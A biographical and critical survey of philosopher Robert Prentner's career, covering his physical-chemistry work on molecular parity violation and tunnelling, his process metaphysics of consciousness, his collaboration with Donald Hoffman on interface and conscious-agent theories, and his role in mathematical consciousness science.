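# Robert Prentner: career and work of a philosopher of mind and mathematical consciousness researcher

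## Career in outline, and training in chemistry and philosophy at ETH Zürich (2003–2018)

Robert Prentner is a philosopher of mind who trained first as a physical chemist and now studies consciousness with mathematical tools. Since March 2024 he has been Assistant Professor at ShanghaiTech University's Institute of Humanities, a tenure-track post according to his home page, *About me*. The university's news item *Daoist thought reshapes unity of science* (October 2025) still gives him that title. He holds doctorates in physical chemistry and philosophy, both from ETH Zürich. Between Zürich and Shanghai he worked in California with the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, and then in Munich. He also co-organises Models of Consciousness, a conference series for people who build formal models of conscious experience.

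The table follows Prentner's own *CV*. The dates of his first degree come from his staff page, ShanghaiTech University's *Assistant Professor Robert Prentner* (2024).

| Period | Institution | Degree or post | Senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | ETH Zürich | Master of Science, Interdisciplinary Sciences (physical chemistry) | – |
| 2009–2013 | ETH Zürich, Laboratory of Physical Chemistry | Doctor of Science (physical chemistry) | Martin Quack |
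| 2012 | ETH Zürich | Master of Arts, History and Philosophy of Knowledge | – |
| Jan–Mar 2013 | Stanford University, Center for the Explanation of Consciousness | Visiting Research Scholar | Paul Skokowski |
| Apr–Aug 2013 | ETH Zürich, Laboratory of Physical Chemistry | Researcher | Martin Quack |
| Sept 2013–July 2017 | ETH Zürich, Chair of Philosophy | Doctor of Science (philosophy); also associate lecturer from Feb 2014 to June 2017 | Michael Hampe |
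| Sept–Dec 2014 | University of Sydney, Centre for the Foundations of Science | Visitor | Stephen Gaukroger |
| Oct 2017–June 2018 | ETH Zürich, Biocommunication | Senior Assistant | Consuelo De Moraes |
| July 2018–June 2020 | University of California, Irvine, Department of Cognitive Sciences | Assistant Specialist | Donald Hoffman |
| July 2020–Aug 2021 | Several clients in the United States and Munich; ETH Zürich | Research consultant; scientific guest | – |
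| Feb 2021–Jan 2023 | Florida Atlantic University, Center for the Future Mind | Senior Research Fellow | Susan Schneider |
| Sept 2021–Feb 2024 | LMU Munich, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | Postdoctoral Fellow | Christian List |
| Since Mar 2024 | ShanghaiTech University, Institute of Humanities | Assistant Professor | – |

Prentner's CV and staff page differ in small ways. The staff page gives 2012 as the end of the chemistry doctorate, but the CV and the thesis both give 2013, so 2013 is correct. The Irvine position is "Assistant Specialist" on the CV and "Postdoc" on the staff page. Only the staff page calls the Florida fellowship honorary, which would explain how Prentner could hold it for seventeen months alongside a post in Munich.

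The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with existential risks, credits him in *Professor Robert Prentner* with the Willi Studer Prize for the best diploma of his year in 2008 and the ETH Medal for his chemistry dissertation. His own CV lists neither prize, so for now the foundation is the only source for both.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Chemists call such molecules chiral and the two forms enantiomers. They traditionally assumed that both forms have exactly the same energy, because they thought the laws of physics were the same for an object and its mirror image. In 1956 and 1957, physicists discovered that this symmetry does not hold strictly, which is known as parity violation (Quack, Seyfang and Wichmann, 2022). It is caused by the weak nuclear force,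 which also drives some kinds of radioactive decay. If this force also acts inside molecules, one enantiomer should have slightly less energy than the other.

The expected energy difference is less than a femtoelectronvolt, a millionth of a billionth of an electronvolt, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. For one much-studied molecule, methane with three of its hydrogens replaced by bromine, chlorine and fluorine, theory predicts about 10⁻¹¹ joules per mole, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolts per molecule. The heat energy of a molecule at room temperature is about 0.025 electronvolts, some 250 trillion times more. Chemists long considered the difference impossible to measure. Martin Quack, who supervised Prentner's first doctorate, thought it could be measured, partly because his group's calculations had raised the predicted values by an order of magnitude. The European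 Research Council funded the idea with an Advanced Grant of about €1.58 million, according to CORDIS, and this appears to be the grant that paid for the last part of Prentner's doctoral research.

His thesis is called *Tunneldynamik und Paritätsverletzung in chiralen und achiralen Molekülen* (2013), or "Tunnelling dynamics and parity violation in chiral and achiral molecules". Anyone who wants to find parity violation in molecules has to understand tunnelling very well. An energy barrier separates a molecule's left-handed form from its right-handed one, and quantum mechanics lets the molecule tunnel through the barrier even when it doesn't have enough energy to climb it. Hydrogen peroxide switches hands this way within picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A molecule that does so has no stable left or right form whose energies one could compare. Parity violation dominates only when tunnelling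 is so slow that the energy splitting it produces is smaller than the energy difference that parity violation creates between the two forms.

Prentner also supervised Gunther Wichmann's bachelor's thesis on parity violation and molecular motion in H₂S₂, a sulphur relative of hydrogen peroxide. Wichmann was later the third author of the 2022 review.

### Phenol and the molecular quantum switch

Phenol is not chiral, which makes it a good molecule to practise on. It is a flat ring of six carbon atoms with an OH group attached. The hydrogen of that group lies in the plane of the ring, points to one side or the other, and can swap sides by tunnelling. In ordinary phenol the two positions are equivalent. Replacing a ring hydrogen that lies off the central axis with deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, barely affects the electrons, so the energy barrier stays symmetric. But the heavier atom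 vibrates differently, and a molecule keeps some vibrational energy even at absolute zero, so the two positions (*syn* and *anti*) have slightly different total energies.

Because of this small tilt, the hydrogen stays in either the *syn* or the *anti* position at low energy. When the twisting motion of the OH group is excited enough, tunnelling spreads the hydrogen over both positions at once. Quack's group calls this change tunnelling switching. They wanted to observe it in phenol because the tilt from deuterium is a stand-in for the much smaller tilt that parity violation should cause in a chiral molecule.

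The first phenol paper in *Publications*, Prentner's own list, appeared in *Angewandte Chemie* in 2013, written with Sieghard Albert, Philippe Lerch and Quack. The four used terahertz radiation from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright light, to record phenol's spectrum in enough detail to study the tunnelling. They also described how vibrational energy shifts the balance once deuterium is in the ring. In *A combined Gigahertz and Terahertz (FTIR) spectroscopic investigation of meta-D-phenol*, Albert, Chen and colleagues (2016) later reported direct evidence of switching in phenol with deuterium at the *meta* position, two carbon atoms along the ring from the OH group.

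Two years later, Csaba Fábri, Albert, Ziqiu Chen, Prentner and Quack proposed a use for the effect in *A molecular quantum switch based on tunneling in meta-D-phenol* (2018). The switch has two modes. In one, infrared laser light moves the molecule from the *syn* structure to the *anti* structure. In the other, the operator prepares a superposition, a quantum state in which the molecule has both structures together, and tracks it through a spectrum that changes with time. The switch is a proposal based on calculated and measured energy levels, not a working component. The idea is still current in Quack's field, and the full title of a recent review, *Molecular Chirality* (2026), mentions the switch.

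By 2018 Prentner had finished his second doctorate. His chemistry papers kept appearing for five years after he left the laboratory for philosophy.

### From panpsychism to a second doctorate

Prentner began moving from chemistry to philosophy while he was still doing doctoral research in chemistry. In 2012 he completed a master's thesis called *Der Panpsychismus und das Bewusstseinsproblem* ("Panpsychism and the problem of consciousness"). The problem concerns phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain or see red. Most scientists lean towards physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Panpsychists find it unintelligible that entirely unconscious matter should ever produce experience, and conclude that consciousness, or something like it, is a basic and widespread feature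 of nature.

In January 2013 he began a three-month stay at a Stanford centre devoted to explaining consciousness. He then returned to Quack's laboratory until August and began his philosophical doctorate in September, on a project called "Chemistry & Consciousness". In late 2014 he spent four months in Sydney with Stephen Gaukroger, a historian of science and philosophy. At ETH he taught a course on the philosophy of chemistry and co-taught one with Norman Sieroka on ways of symbolising the mind. He joined the editorial team of the journal *Mind and Matter* in 2015.

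Prentner's supervisor was Michael Hampe, who had studied human biology as well as philosophy. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Michael Hampe*, Hampe's doctorate dealt with the metaphysics of perception in Alfred North Whitehead. Whitehead is the main figure behind process metaphysics, the view that reality consists of processes and relations rather than lasting substances. He features in much of Prentner's later writing, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

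The second thesis, *Die Entstehung der Objekte. Überlegungen zu einer exakten Wissenschaft von Bewusstsein* (2017), translates as "The genesis of objects: reflections on an exact science of consciousness". The title suggests that the thesis is about how the objects of experience come about and what a rigorous science of consciousness would look like. Two articles from the same period give the arguments in detail.

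### Do molecules matter to consciousness?

Prentner's training in chemistry shows most clearly in *Consciousness: A Molecular Perspective* (2017). He objects that researchers look for consciousness either in networks of neurons or in fundamental physics, and skip the level in between. He thinks the usual view, that chemistry only supplies the material neurons are made of, is wrong whatever one's metaphysics.

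Prentner sketches several ways a physicalist could link molecules to experience. A hormone or an enzyme might take part in a reaction that alters experience directly. A process such as proton tunnelling, which he had studied earlier, might act through the genes, or a chemical reaction might shape the signals between neurons. Such a mechanism might reduce a feature of experience to chemistry by fully explaining it. The relation might instead be the weaker one of supervenience, in which experience cannot change without some change in the molecules but is explained at a higher level. Prentner expects a mixture of the two.

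He then criticizes substrate-independence, the assumption that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what the system is made of. He says computers behave like this only because engineers went to great lengths to stop the continuous physics of the hardware from disturbing the digital signals, and nobody did this for the brain. Neurons may fire in an all-or-nothing way, but the chemical transmission between them varies by degree. He therefore questions why a theory of consciousness should treat the neuron as a simple on-off unit and ignore what happens inside it.

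This is a good question for any theory built on binary units, but it is less damaging to substrate-independence itself. A defender can reply that any molecular details that matter do so because they change the processing, and that a finer description of the processing would capture them. To block that reply, Prentner would need two systems that process information identically at every relevant level but differ in experience. The article offers no such case, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for one.

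The argument about panpsychism is the most original part. Panpsychists must explain how the proto-consciousness of billions of electrons could add up to one person's experience, which philosophers call the combination problem. Prentner points out that chemistry is the textbook science of how combination produces new properties, so molecules are a natural place to look for the answer. But there is no sharp line between organic and inorganic chemistry, so if proto-consciousness survives into the molecules of a living cell, rocks and chairs probably have some too. Researchers might even investigate this by experiment, as synthetic biologists do with the origins of life.

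A panpsychist who finds this absurd can say that proto-consciousness exists in electrons, vanishes when they form molecules and returns in brains. Prentner calls this "gapped" panpsychism and dismisses it because it needs one explanation for the disappearance and another for the return, and because it restores the division of nature into conscious and unconscious parts that panpsychism set out to avoid. That objection seems right, and it leaves the panpsychist in a difficult position. The article makes a case for doing the research but doesn't supply a molecular mechanism for any particular experience.

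### Rethinking the hard problem

The second article, *Process Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Prentner, 2018), goes deeper into metaphysics. It addresses the "hard problem of consciousness", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of how physical, chemical or biological facts could account for phenomenal consciousness. Prentner accepts that phenomenal consciousness is real and should be taken seriously, but he argues that the problem is ill posed and attributes this to three assumptions.

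One assumption is that experience is built from qualia, private qualities like the redness of red, which have no inner structure and which nobody can describe except by pointing to their own case. Prentner also doubts that feeling and function can be separated except in thought. In people the two nearly always occur together, and it is unclear what experiment could separate them. The last assumption is that cognition belongs to the body and qualia to the mind, as René Descartes might have said. This fits badly with research on embodied cognition, which treats brain, body and surroundings as a single system of feedback loops.

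Whitehead called the underlying error the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness". People commit it when they abstract something from a changing process and then treat the abstraction as a solid thing. Prentner suggests that qualia may be abstractions of this kind, drawn from an organism's interactions with its environment. He also wants philosophers to reread older attempts to describe how experience is organised, including the early work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the systematic study of the structure of experience from the first-person point of view.

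To replace talk of substances he turns to mereology, the logic of parts and wholes, and separates two issues. Do the parts come first, or does the whole? And does being a part mean the same thing everywhere, or does it depend on the context? The combinations yield four models:

- In the classical model parts come first and parthood is always the same relation, as with the components of a machine.
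- In the functional model parts still come first, but something counts as a part because of what it does. A heart is an organ because it pumps blood, though it has a weight and a location regardless.
- In the unitary model no property of the part makes sense without the whole. His example is quantum entanglement, where the whole system has a definite state and its particles may not.
- In the social model membership is uniform but the whole fixes everything else, as a constitution fixes the rights of citizens whatever their occupation.

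Most neuroscience assumes that the brain assembles perceptions from signals sent by the senses. Prentner contrasts this with the neurologist Jason Brown's "microgenetic" theory, in which perception starts from an undivided mental state that gradually differentiates, and outside stimuli only limit how it does so. If something like this is right, the question to ask about consciousness is how a whole divides into distinguishable parts, rather than which small pieces add up to it.

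He treats mental causation similarly. A biologist will explain a change in a cell's internal state by the chemicals outside it, and the cell's movement by something inside it. Both explanations are fine, but neither is complete, because inside and outside form a loop across the cell's boundary. "Puzzles of causation arise if we try to linearize what is circular", Prentner writes. He thinks that when hunger sends someone to the fridge, the feeling is part of the larger process rather than a separate push on the body, and may limit which paths that process can take.

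The example of the cell supports Prentner's argument less than he suggests. It shows how circular causation works, but we can explain what the cell does without supposing that it feels anything. We still need a reason to think that experience contributes something where it does occur. Prentner sees the danger of making consciousness a by-product that does nothing, and answers that it could ground or constrain events without directly causing them. He cites a model by Walter Freeman and Giuseppe Vitiello as an example of such a role, but does not work out such a role himself.

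A committed defender of the hard problem will also object that even after describing every relation, one can still ask why any of them should feel like something. Prentner concedes that consciousness may have an aspect that no structure captures, but he claims that philosophers have put far too much into that category, far too quickly. He also admits that the analysis leaves out time, without which a philosophy of process is hard to distinguish from a philosophy of mere structure.

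Prentner later took the idea that wholes come before parts much further in *Bewusstsein und Beziehung* ("Consciousness and relation"), a 2022 outline for a book in German. He describes consciousness as an undivided whole prior to both mind and matter, and perception as the emergence of objects that refer back to it. He compares this to waking up in the morning, when smells, sunlight and yesterday's worries slowly take shape. In his view, this change happens within consciousness, so it would be odd to say that consciousness itself comes into being at that moment. Stones are part of what someone perceives but are not conscious themselves, which distinguishes his view from cruder kinds of panpsychism. In 2018 he had recommended replacing questions about the nature of mind and matter with questions about relations between processes, but by 2022 he was offering a rather bold answer to the original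 question.

### An interlude with insects

Between his second doctorate and his move to California, Prentner took a job unrelated to his other work. From October 2017 to June 2018 he worked in Consuelo De Moraes's biocommunication group at ETH, on a joint project with Bühler AG, a Swiss maker of food-processing machinery. The project led to two patent filings, dated 2018 and 2019, which list Prentner as one of seven contributors. They concern the processing of insect larvae, which the Lifeboat Foundation identifies as black soldier fly larvae for food and animal feed. The foundation says that he "holds a patent", but the numbers on his publication list are for a European and an international application, not granted patents.

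In July 2018 he moved to Irvine to work with Hoffman. According to the same biography, a mobility fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation supported him.

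## Work with Donald Hoffman on perception and conscious agents (2017–2024)

Prentner began publishing with Donald Hoffman before moving to California. In 2017, while still in Zürich, he wrote *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding* with Hoffman, Chris Fields and Chetan Prakash. In *Dr Goff, Tear Down This Wall!* (2021), Prentner cited the paper for the idea that objects are "error-corrected representations of fitness consequences". On this view, the apple a person sees is a compact summary of how eating it would affect that person's chances of surviving and having children.

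Besides doing research in Hoffman's group at Irvine, Prentner taught a course on the mind-body problem, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The foundation also reports that he had a Swiss mobility fellowship. This seems right, because Prentner and Fields (2019) credit the Swiss National Science Foundation with funding his work (grant P2EZP1_175109) in *Using AI Methods to Evaluate a Minimal Model for Perception*. During this period he also spoke at TEDxKC, a TED-style event in Kansas City.

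Prakash is a mathematician at California State University, San Bernardino, and Fields is an independent researcher in the south of France. The other regular collaborator is Manish Singh, a psychologist at Rutgers University. In Edge's *Realism Is False*, Hoffman lists Prentner and these three as members of the team working on the mathematics of his theory.

Hoffman already had two theories when Prentner joined him, and one can accept either without the other. The interface theory of perception holds that the senses evolved to guide useful action and do not show reality as it is. Conscious agent theory takes interacting conscious agents, rather than space, time and matter, as fundamental.

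### Perception as a user interface

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it hides the voltages inside the machine. He thinks space and time are the desktop and physical objects are the icons. People should still take the icons seriously and get out of the way of a train, just as they shouldn't drag a file's icon to the bin if they want to keep the file.

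In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields and colleagues, with Prentner as fourth of five authors, set out to prove that evolution generally doesn't favour accurate senses. Most perception researchers think that it does, at least roughly. The paper calls a perception veridical if it preserves a structure that exists in the world. For example, hearing a stronger sound wave as louder preserves order. Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving map a homomorphism.

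Natural selection works through payoffs, and a thing's payoff depends on which organism uses it and for what. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry human, and they don't help either one find a mate. The paper therefore holds the organism, its condition and its type of action fixed, and studies the function that assigns a payoff to each state of the world.

Their example is a creature that eats "stuph" and sees only two shades of grey. Suppose, for illustration, that stuph comes in six equally common amounts and that a medium amount is best.

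| Amount of stuph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Creature tuned to quantity sees | dark | dark | dark | light | light | light |
| Creature tuned to payoff sees | dark | dark | light | light | dark | dark |

The creature tuned to quantity gets an average of 4.3 on both light and dark patches, so its colours don't help it choose. The creature tuned to payoff eats on light patches and gets 9 every time. But this difference depends on having only two shades. A creature that saw all six amounts correctly could learn to eat at 3 and 4 and do just as well as the one tuned to payoff.

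The theorems concern how often a payoff function preserves structure. With four states of the world and four payoff values, a little over a fifth of the functions that reach the maximum payoff somewhere also preserve order. With ten of each, about one in 67,000 do, and the proportion goes to zero as the numbers grow. The paper proves similar results for two kinds of symmetry and, in most cases, for the structures needed to describe probabilities. It concludes that natural selection almost surely makes our perceptions of these structures non-veridical.

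The proofs concern payoff functions, and applying them to perception requires further assumptions. One is that every payoff function is equally likely, including a function on which 20% oxygen is ideal, 21% is deadly and 22% is ideal again. Prentner and his coauthors defend this as the neutral choice and doubt that anyone can justify another. But smooth functions seem to deserve more weight, because similar conditions usually have similar effects on a body. Even a smooth function can fail to preserve the order of oxygen levels, though, since both too little and too much oxygen are harmful. The modest conclusion that useful perception need not preserve the world's structure still holds.

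One could also reply that perception might be nearly veridical. Prentner and his co-authors answer that a payoff function close to preserving a real structure will also be close to preserving countless structures that don't exist, so selection does not favour the real one in particular. This is a better argument against the view that evolution guarantees true perception than for the claim that our senses get everything wrong.

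*Fusions of Consciousness* (Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner, 2023) states the result much more strongly, giving a probability of zero that evolution has ever shaped any sensory system to report any true structure of reality. This claim goes well beyond the 2020 theorems, which cover four structures. The 2020 paper lists others, including topologies and metrics, that still need study.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

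The best-known objection is that the argument undermines itself. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at organisms, fossils and DNA, so if perception is unreliable, there is less reason to trust the theory. Prakash and colleagues reply that they need only the abstract core of evolution (variation, selection and retention), which makes no assumptions about what organisms are made of. A related worry is that evolution also produced our capacity for logic and mathematics, which may therefore be unreliable too. Hoffman and colleagues answer that each capacity needs separate study, and that selection rewards some skill in reasoning about payoffs, such as recognizing that two bites of a pear are worth more than one, regardless of what a pear really is.

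These replies are enough to support a conditional argument that anyone who trusts the senses because natural selection shaped them must take into account what the mathematics of selection implies. But they don't make the theory independent evidence about what lies behind the senses, because the reasons for believing that selection happened also came through the senses.

The philosopher Philip Goff objected that our ability to judge from a face or a voice that someone is sad also evolved, so if we distrust our eyes, we should equally doubt that other people are conscious. Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner answered that their argument has two separate steps. The first uses evolution to argue that the senses are an interface, and the second proposes that other conscious agents lie behind it. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the evolutionary argument doesn't support the second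 step.

The stuph example raises another objection. If more stuph is always better, and the payoff equals the amount, the creature tuned to quantity gets 5 on light patches while the other gets 3.5 on either shade. Real animals have many goals, and in 2022 Berke and colleagues used evolutionary simulations to argue that a perceptual system that serves changing goals but can't change with them has to represent the world truthfully. Hoffman and colleagues reject the assumption of a single fixed mapping. They say that vision and touch represent the same kitten differently at the same time, and that attention can make a sense supply more detail. This shows that an animal can have several mappings at once, but not that vision switches to a new one whenever the animal wants something else, so the objection still has force.

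Prentner, Hoffman and their co-author deny that neurons cause experience, even though suppressing area V4 on the left side of the brain with a magnetic device stops a person seeing colour on the right. They compare the brain to a racket in a virtual-reality tennis game. The ball moves when the player moves the racket, but the computer causes the movement. The comparison shows that their view can accommodate the experiment, but the view would accommodate any other result just as easily, which is a weakness.

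### A network that learns to perceive

In Prentner's most hands-on paper from Irvine, he and Fields studied when a group of very simple agents behaves like a single perceiver. They built a network of 16 agents, each either excited or not, and treated this state as a yes-or-no experience. Three of the agents receive a three-bit input, and each bit has a 5% chance of randomly flipping. An agent becomes excited when the number of its excited neighbours falls between two thresholds, then rests for one step.

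A finite network like this always settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. Prentner and Fields took the attractor to be what the network perceives. They then searched for good thresholds using a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection, over 50 generations of 25 networks each. The best fifth of each generation survived, and offspring of the fitter networks replaced the rest. A network's score was the number of bits its attractor carried about the intended input. Noise limited the score to 2.14 out of 3 bits.

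They compared the evolved networks with two fixed rules. Under the majority rule an agent becomes excited if at least half its neighbours are, and under the strictest rule only if all of them are.

| Network | Bits before evolution | Bits after evolution | Majority rule | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, with hubs | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 0.38 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

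The attractors of the evolved networks generally looked nothing like the inputs, which Prentner and Fields considered consistent with the interface theory. This is weak support, because their score rewards a network for telling inputs apart, whether or not its attractors resemble them. The score also rewards a network for keeping as much information about the input as possible, which is a kind of truth-tracking. And thresholds tuned separately for 16 agents should outperform one rule imposed on all of them.

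The numbers aren't very stable either. In *Attracting Sets in Perceptual Networks*, Prentner (2020) published the specification, free Python code, and results for slightly different networks. In those results, the grid did best, at 1.92 bits, and the sparse network reached only 1.74. Both papers warn that the results have had no rigorous statistical assessment. The authors also say that stable patterns and success at a task aren't enough to make a network a true agent, which would need at least some way of making decisions.

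### The reply to Philip Goff

Prentner's 2021 reply to Goff's book *Galileo's Error* addressed the difficulty of explaining why people agree about objects if objects exist only on each perceiver's interface. Goff is a panpsychist who thinks that physics describes only the structure of matter and that consciousness is matter's intrinsic nature. Prentner welcomes Goff's attack on physicalism but suspects that his sharp line between structure and intrinsic nature is a "dualism in disguise". He wants statements about physical objects and about experience to differ only by degree, since both concern what appears on someone's interface. He also puts more faith in mathematics than Goff does.

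Prentner's example is the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. A player sees a pedestrian, decides to turn the wheel and then sees the car swerve. The code contains nothing that resembles a wheel or a pedestrian, and a player can do well without knowing the code. Prentner asks what would make such a world look real, rather than what reality is made of. Objects must stay reasonably stable, actions must have consistent effects, and whatever the player can't influence must behave predictably.

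Agreement between players is harder to explain. A synaesthete may see blue on hearing middle C, and Prentner asks how different two interfaces can be before their owners can no longer coordinate. He suggests that the answer might come from information theory or category theory, and calls it "explanatorily lazy" to say that everyone is simply looking at the same public objects. But he does not propose a mechanism, and until he has one, shared public objects remain the only explanation for why two laboratories get the same measurement.

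He is more cautious in this article than in the papers with Hoffman. He attributes the idea that the universe consists of conscious agents to "some" interface theorists, who add it to the basic theory, and he uses "agent" to mean little more than a process linking perceptions to actions.

### Conscious agents

Hoffman and Prakash set out the stronger view in *Objects of Consciousness* (2014). Fields, Hoffman, Prakash and Singh (2018) extended it to networks. Prentner did not co-write either paper.

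In the original definition, a conscious agent has six parts: a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions, three kernels, and a counter that records how many times the kernels have run. The kernels are tables of probabilities that connect the two sets with the world, one each for perceiving, deciding and acting. In the 2023 version, the world replaces the counter in this list and is itself a network of conscious agents.

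A small example shows how the kernels fit together. Suppose an agent can experience only red or green, can only stay or move, and faces a world with two states:

- **Deciding:** after red it always stays. After green it stays with probability 0.25 and moves with probability 0.75.
- **Acting:** staying leads to world state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.1. Moving reverses these odds.
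- **Perceiving:** state 1 always looks red and state 2 always looks green.

The chance that red follows green is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Multiplying the three tables gives all the transition probabilities at once.

| Experience now | Next is red | Next is green |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Hoffman and colleagues call this table the qualia kernel. It keeps only the order in which experiences follow one another, leaving out the agent's decisions, its actions and the world. They suggest that it might account for what experience is like, but it's hard to see how, since the same table could describe a lamp that switches between red and green. They complain that no existing theory explains why a given brain state must be the taste of chocolate and not vanilla, but their own theory takes the tastes as given. To their credit, they acknowledge this, and say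 that if experience has to be stipulated, they would rather stipulate only experience and then derive physics.

### Fusing agents and deriving physics

Prentner had approached the combination problem through chemistry in 2017. *Fusions of Consciousness* uses mathematics instead. It starts with one agent that can experience only red and another that can experience only green, and treats the pair as a single agent with a two-row table like the one above. The entries for switching colour, here 0.1 and 0.3, show how the two interact.

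As the agent in the example keeps running, its starting point matters less and less. If it starts with red, its chance of experiencing red is 0.9 after one step and 0.84 after two. If it starts with green, the chance is 0.3 after one step and 0.48 after two. Both approach 0.75, and in the limit the two rows of the table are identical. Prentner and his co-authors interpret this as the fusion of two agents into one, with a single new experience in place of red and green.

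The algebra of that limit is correct, but the interpretation doesn't follow from it. When the rows are identical, the present colour no longer affects the next one. An agent that sees red three times out of four at random is still seeing red and green, and nothing in the table implies that they become a new colour.

The earlier step, combination, also has a gap. The joint agent is formed from the product of the two agents' sets of experiences. The product of a set containing only red and a set containing only green has one member, the pair (red, green), so it can't produce a table with two rows. The paper also assumes as an axiom that two agents can interact to any degree, and conjectures that one could always build a network that makes them do so.

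Many physicists doubt that space and time are fundamental. Probing shorter distances takes more energy, and at around 10⁻³³ centimetres the energy would create a black hole that prevents the measurement. Some physicists now use geometric objects that don't presuppose space and time, such as the amplituhedron, to calculate particle collisions. Decorated permutations, which are rearrangements of a list with some extra labelling, encode much of the information these calculations need.

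Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner give an exact rule for turning any agent's transition table into a decorated permutation. They conjecture that a particle is a projection of a group of agents whose states can all lead to one another, but they have not derived the mass, momentum or spin of any particle. The rule also discards nearly everything about the agents. For example, every two-state table in which red can lead to green and green to red yields the same permutation, whatever the probabilities.

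They prove that in a chain of experiences whose overall uncertainty never changes, uncertainty about later experiences, given knowledge of the first, can only stay the same or grow. In their example, knowing that the agent began with red helps a lot in predicting the next step but hardly at all in predicting the hundredth. They suggest that the arrow of time is a by-product of this kind of partial view. The proof is sound and uses standard information theory, but it applies to any such chain, conscious or not.

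Goff doubted the need for a new layer of mathematics beneath physics that would only reproduce the same predictions. Hoffman and Prentner reply that physicists have already found structures beneath space and time, and that their own aim is to explain where those structures come from. This is a fair answer about their motivation, but they have no prediction to test yet.

### Artificial intelligence and the simulation argument

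In *Interfacing consciousness* (2024), Prentner and Hoffman apply both theories to artificial intelligence. Prentner, by then in Shanghai, wrote the first draft. He and Hoffman think that consciousness comes first and that computation is only how the activity of conscious agents looks through an interface, so computing can't create consciousness. They therefore disagree with the many researchers who expect computers to become conscious once they run the right computations.

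They don't think this rules out AI consciousness, and they suggest that AI could help people reshape their own interface and learn about conscious agents that already exist, though people would still have to do the understanding themselves. This leaves open whether any particular AI system has experiences. According to the 2023 paper, people are interacting with conscious agents whatever they look at, including rocks, so the theory gives no obvious way to distinguish a chatbot from a pocket calculator in this respect.

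Prentner and Hoffman also discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom reasoned that if future societies run many simulations of their ancestors, and the simulated people are conscious, then we are probably simulated ourselves. Prentner and Hoffman object that consciousness isn't a physical system and so can't be simulated. A physicalist might instead object that consciousness depends on what a system is made of, much as Prentner argued in 2017 when he criticized substrate-independence. He and Hoffman now consider that objection easy to counter, because a sufficiently detailed simulation could reproduce any physical system.

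Prentner and Hoffman conclude that we live in a simulation that runs in consciousness, in which the world around us is how the activity of other agents appears to us. This conclusion shares only the word "simulation" with Bostrom's. His argument depends on simulated people outnumbering the original ones. Prentner and Hoffman have no comparable count, so their argument gives someone who doubts conscious agent theory no new reason to accept it.

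## Mathematical consciousness science in Munich and Florida (2019–2024)

Conscious agent theory is one of many attempts to describe consciousness mathematically. Other theorists start from the brain, information or quantum physics, and for years most of them worked in isolation. From 2019 Prentner helped to organise them into a field. In his own papers, he turned to more general questions, such as which aspects of an experience mathematics can describe and how to compare rival theories.

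The field is now called mathematical consciousness science. Johannes Kleiner, who worked at the same Munich centre as Prentner, compares it to mathematical physics. But in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* (2024), he doesn't take its usefulness for granted. He counts at least 39 scientific theories of consciousness, most of them not mathematical, and thinks that research is progressing well anyway. One of his better arguments for mathematics is that a theory meant to cover brains, computers and hurricanes needs a language that can describe all three.

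### The conferences and the association

The first Models of Consciousness conference took place at Oxford's Mathematical Institute from 9 to 12 September 2019. Kleiner led the organising team, which included Prentner, according to *Models of Consciousness* (2019), the programme from OMCAN, an Oxford network for the mathematics of consciousness. The speakers included the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that conscious understanding is not computation, and Hoffman's collaborator Chetan Prakash. The organisers scheduled eight discussion sessions, a format they have kept.

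The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) grew out of this circle, and its constitution is dated 8 January 2021. AMCS says it was founded because more and more researchers expected mathematics to matter in explaining consciousness, and because their conferences, online seminars and special journal issues needed coordination. It aims to support non-mathematical research rather than replace it. The association included over 150 researchers in April 2023 and more than 200 by August 2024.

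In *Science Probes the Frontiers of Quantum and Mathematical Consciousness*, Myers credits the mathematician Lenore Blum, who was president of AMCS, with founding it, but also quotes the association's own account, in which it developed from an informal community. Prentner belonged to that community. In *reflections on Models of Consciousness 6* (2025), he writes that he has been involved "since its inception", and the Lifeboat Foundation lists him as an affiliated member from January 2021. He was then working as a consultant, partly for clients in Munich, where AMCS has its address.

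The second conference was held online in 2021. Prentner returned to Stanford for the third, in September 2022, where he was again one of the organisers and gave a talk. In his abstract, printed in OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022), he complained that most theories of consciousness leave it unclear which properties of experience they are about. The series returned to Oxford in 2023 and moved to Bamberg in 2024, where AI consciousness was a core theme. Prentner was the main organiser of the 2025 conference in Sapporo.

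### The 2023 open letter

On 26 April 2023 AMCS published an open letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*. Prentner signed it, as did his collaborators Chris Fields, Ian Durham and Susan Schneider. Other signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. The letter lists signatories but no authors, so there is no evidence that Prentner helped write it.

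The AMCS open letter appeared a few weeks after another open letter had called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. The AMCS signatories took no position on a pause. They asked technology companies, scientists and society to speed up research on consciousness, particularly to develop mathematical tools for telling whether an artificial system is conscious.

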